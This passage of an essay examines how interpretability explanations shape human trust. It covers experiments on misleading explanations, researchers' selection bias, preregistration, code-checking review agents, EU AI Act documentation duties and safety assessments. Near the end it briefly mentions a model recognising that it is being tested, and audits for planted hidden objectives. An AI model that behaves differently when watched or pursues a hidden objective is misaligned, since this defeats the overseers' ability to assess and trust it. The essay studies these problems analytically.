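| Cases for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

People accepted the most wrong answers when they read a one-sided explanation and the fewest when they read a two-sided one. The ranking changes when the measure is false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with a one-sided explanation would accept 74 of the right ones and 58 of the wrong ones, so their false trust is 58/132, or 43.9 per cent. People with no explanation would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong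 answers, which gives 47.3 per cent, the highest of any group. False trust was lower with one-sided explanations than with none because they raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones.

These differences are also uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the 11-percentage-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations has a standard error of about 7 points and could be due to chance.

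A second model wrote the one-sided explanations after the first model had answered, so they contained no record of how the first model reached its answer. Yet in 83 per cent of cases, people said these explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the first model's own written reasoning. People's feeling that they understand a process is therefore poor evidence that an explanation describes it.

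Accurate information can mislead too. Some researchers use the term "trust junk" for material that makes people trust a model without telling them anything useful about it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested its effect with a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

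The 83 participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass, after seeing the model's prediction. One group saw the candidate's profile and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups.

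A long list of correct feature descriptions could have the same effect on someone reading about a language model, because the list might still omit the mechanism that matters.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel reported a preregistered experiment on charts that explain a model's decisions, such as a heatmap of the parts of a circuit board that led a model to classify it as defective. Each of 128 people rated seven charts twice, once without and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol explaining the chart. The texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The increases were largest among people with the least experience of such charts.

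Participants only rated statements such as "I understand how the model works", and nobody tested whether they understood the models any better. The researchers had also told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant improvements in accuracy in the texts, and such claims could increase trust by themselves. The text about the circuit board, for example, reported that such heatmaps had raised human inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent.

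Explanations can help when people are able to check them. An inspector shown a highlighted part of a circuit board can look there and see whether a component is missing. Someone who reads that a model's "honesty" feature was active has no similar way to check, and must rely on whoever named the feature. Technical training may not prevent misplaced trust, since Truss and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations.

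### How researchers arrive at an attractive story

Researchers can mislead themselves as well as their readers, because they choose which results to pursue and show. A team that examines 2,000 features and finds 100 that are easy to describe can fill a paper with convincing examples while knowing almost nothing about the other 1,900. Critics of early work on image classifiers noticed this problem in published pictures of what neurons respond to, which looked much clearer than pictures for neurons picked at random. Showing a random sample beside the chosen examples would let readers see the difference.

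Many circuit studies use behaviours that a person could program in a few lines, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers can find a mechanism more easily when they can guess the algorithm in advance. But people use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so success on the simple ones may make networks seem easier to interpret than they are. Few papers report how many tasks the researchers considered before choosing one.

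Analyses that a team tries and drops are also hidden from readers. A researcher who looks for a link between a feature and a concept might try five layers, three scores and two sets of prompts, which makes 30 analyses. If no link exists and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 30 independent analyses have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one. Real analyses overlap, which lowers the chance, but a reader who sees only the successful one can't correct for the rest. This can happen without dishonesty, because each change of layer or score can seem like a sensible improvement at the time.

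A feature's name adds meaning that the measurements may not support. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. If it were active while a model wrote about galaxies, "the God feature was active" would suggest that the model was thinking about religion, whereas "a feature for awe was active" would not. This error is harder to notice than the one with the coffee feature that was active on coffins, because the name "God" is close to right.

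The personality chart in *Neural Transparency* has a similar problem. Its sycophancy scale runs from "sycophantic" to "honest", but someone who never flatters can still lie, so a low sycophancy score does not justify the label "honest". A user deciding whether to believe the chatbot would probably care more about that label than about how the score was calculated.

Researchers can treat an appealing explanation as a guess and test it on data that wasn't used to produce it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) did this in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* for a simple classifier that worked from individual words, so their study doesn't concern internal representations. The classifier had learned to associate the word "Chicago" with fake reviews of Chicago hotels. Language models generated a possible explanation, that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names, and eight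 more about other words.

Qu and colleagues turned the nine guesses into scores for each review and trained a new classifier on them. It did better on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles than a classifier trained on the words alone, so the guesses captured real differences between fake and genuine reviews. Some of the nine could still be wrong, since the researchers tested them together. The result also shows what fake reviews have in common, but doesn't explain why the original classifier gave "Chicago" so much weight.

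### Whether the variables are subjective

Some critics think the problem with names is more basic. They start from the fact that a causal claim needs variables, which no causal method can supply. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made this point about whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until someone says how people's weight would change, because losing weight through exercise has different effects from losing it through illness.

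On this view, the claim "this attention head makes the model truthful" is also poorly defined, because someone has to decide which answers count as truthful, even though researchers can set the head's output to an exact value. A different definition could lead to a different conclusion. In *Neural Transparency*, for example, an empathetic answer was in practice one that GPT-4.1-mini rated above 50 out of 100 for empathy. Methods that find features without labels also depend on human judgment, since people choose the training data and the algorithm and decide whether the results look sensible.

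The critics think researchers can still pursue causal claims. They propose that researchers define each variable in ordinary language, have a language model apply the definition, and have people check a sample of its labels. Others could then repeat the labelling and dispute it. The human check is essential because a language model can consistently misapply a definition.

The best reply is that choosing a variable does not make the findings about it a matter of opinion. Physicists chose to describe gases by temperature and pressure, but heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure whatever anyone thinks. Some variables are also better choices than others because they let researchers predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet. The comparison with obesity is also inexact, because "replace this activation with 0" completely specifies an intervention, whereas "reduce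 this person's weight" does not.

This reply works well for claims such as "removing this head lowers the preference for Paris by three points", but less well for claims about truthfulness or deception, where the dispute is over whether the measurement justifies using the word. Predictive success can help researchers there too, but only to choose between proposed definitions. The argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to publish and test their definitions, but it doesn't show that every definition is equally good.

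### Writing the predictions down first

Preregistration means recording predictions and the rules for judging them before seeing the results. It prevents researchers from quietly changing the analysis until it succeeds. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used it in *PHYSSAE*, a study of whether the activations of networks that learn to solve physics equations represent each equation's separate terms. Training penalises these networks whenever their output fails to satisfy the equation. In one of the equations, one term makes a wave steepen as it moves, and another smooths it out through diffusion.

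The researchers first explored other equations freely, using SAEs and probes. They then wrote five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, into their analysis code and stored a timestamped record containing a hash of the code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. After storing the record, they trained nine networks on three new equations, with three random seeds for each equation.

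The thresholds came from 23 null networks, 5 of them untrained and 18 that had learned other equations. To succeed, a probe for a term had to beat 95 per cent of the null networks by a set margin. One prediction was that a simple property, the size of the solution, would fail this test because almost any network represents it. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 checks passed. In the clearest case, a probe accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with a null threshold of 15 per cent.

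In a later check that they label exploratory, Patil and colleagues asked whether each term could be estimated from the network's output, together with position and time. For the steepening terms, these estimates accounted for 81 to 96 per cent of the variation, nearly matching the probe in at least one case. For the diffusion terms, they accounted for only 36 to 70 per cent. The preregistered result is therefore more informative about diffusion than about steepening, and readers know from the exploratory label that this qualification came afterwards.

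The study had an advantage over most work on language models because the terms of an equation have exact definitions. Preregistration would not settle what "deception" means or show that a network uses the information a probe detects. A hash proves only that the code matches the record, so readers who need to know when the researchers made the record have to trust them or an independent registry.

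### Checking the code as well as the paper

A reviewer who reads only a paper can't see whether the code does what the paper describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces AI agents that review both the paper and the code. The agents check whether the claims fit the evidence, rerun the experiments, and test whether the findings hold for a new model or new data.

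They tested the system on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten were AI agents' answers to open questions, and ten came from human researchers. Three of the paper's authors also assessed the work using the same checklists, and agreed with the system more than 80 per cent of the time. The system found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and reported 51 more.

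Readers would not be able to see some of these failures from a paper alone. One project's validation code checked whether an item was on a list, when it should have checked whether the item was suitable for the task. Other projects had missing files or no explanation of how their data had been selected. Versions of the system that couldn't run the code agreed with the people only about 45 per cent of the time on average.

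Over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. Two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents, and a single missing package could count as a failure, so this figure is not an error rate for published research. The system also ran each check three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which made it more likely to find faults. Only one person assessed each project, so we can't tell from the study how often two human reviewers would have agreed.

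Running the same code again tests whether a result is reproducible, but it can't show that a feature is mislabelled, because the feature will be active on the same texts every time. Testing the interpretation on a new model or new data is more demanding, since a wrong interpretation may then lead to a wrong prediction. Only 3 of the 23 items on Bai and colleagues' checklist concern such tests.

### What European law asks companies to document

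Institutions receive interpretations in documents and often cannot repeat the analysis behind them. Article 11 of the *EU AI Act* requires companies to prepare technical documentation for a high-risk AI system before they put it on the market. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act's requirements and give authorities enough clear information to assess its compliance.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what a system's technical documentation must contain. As of May 2026, the list in the European Commission's online copy included the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, the main decisions its designers made and why they made them, what it is meant to optimise, how much its various parameters matter, and what output users should expect.

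The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, has since amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and simplified the documentation for smaller companies. An October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as many hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

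The May wording does not require a circuit, a list of features or any other account of individual activations. A company could describe the general logic of a hiring tool by stating what data it uses, what its training rewards and how it turns scores into recommendations. Mechanistic evidence can add detail, but it also brings the method's uncertainties. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale turned circuit analyses of one small model into statements of the kind Annex IV might call for and found that different defensible settings often gave conflicting statements.

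Companies also have some freedom in how they present an explanation, because legal requirements typically concern only its content and a reasonable level of clarity (*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, 2026). Yet in the bar exam experiment, adding accurate but irrelevant charts changed how often people agreed with a discriminatory model. A document could therefore contain the required information and still give an official the wrong impression.

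Technical standards may eventually narrow this freedom. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one of these standards for high-risk systems was finished, and it covers quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of such systems and calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". The extra time could still help those trying to decide what counts as an adequate account of a system's logic, if the standards bodies take up the question.

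### Interpretability in safety assessments

Developers also use interpretability when they assess new models for safety, as Anthropic did when it altered a direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. One convincing demonstration of a problem may justify more caution, even if researchers disagree about exactly what the direction represents.

It is much harder to use interpretability to show that a model is free of a problem. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the task of making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. The difficulty is partly one of arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find it 60 per cent of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing,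 the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3 per cent.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous mechanism. If a search would detect such a mechanism only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 9.1 per cent, so the search provides almost no information. A more sensitive search that found nothing would be reported in the same way, so readers need to know the detection rate to tell the two results apart.

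Researchers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting known mechanisms in other models and counting how many the search finds, as in the auditing experiment with a hidden objective. The estimate may be too high, since planted mechanisms can be easier to find, but it gives readers a specific figure to dispute when researchers report that they found nothing.

### What readers of these documents need to know

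Which information would help most depends on the claim. General warnings that interpretability is uncertain do little to help someone decide whether to approve a system.

| Claim in a document | What the reader should also be told |
|---|---|
| "This feature tracks honesty." | How the researchers defined honesty, what a random sample of activating texts looks like, and how the feature responds to near misses |
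| "This circuit makes the decision." | Which other circuits passed the same tests, and how often other reasonable settings gave a different one |
| "Changing this direction made the model misbehave." | What happened when researchers changed unrelated directions by the same amount |
| "We found no dangerous mechanism." | How much of the model the search covered, and how often it finds mechanisms that researchers have planted |

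For every claim, readers also need to know what inputs the researchers used and which version of the model they studied, since later training can change the representation. Readers should know how many analyses the team ran, which ones it planned in advance, and whether anyone outside the team has rerun the code. If an important part of the evidence is confidential, the researchers can at least state who was allowed to examine it.

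Adding all this to a document as a long appendix of technical caveats might reassure officials who never work through it. In the bar exam experiment, more information made people trust the model more. It would be safer to put the strongest reason for doubting a claim next to the claim. The exam-problem study tentatively supports this, because people who read both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But those people were judging answers to exam questions, and Correll and colleagues say researchers still need to study how disclosing uncertainty affects trust.
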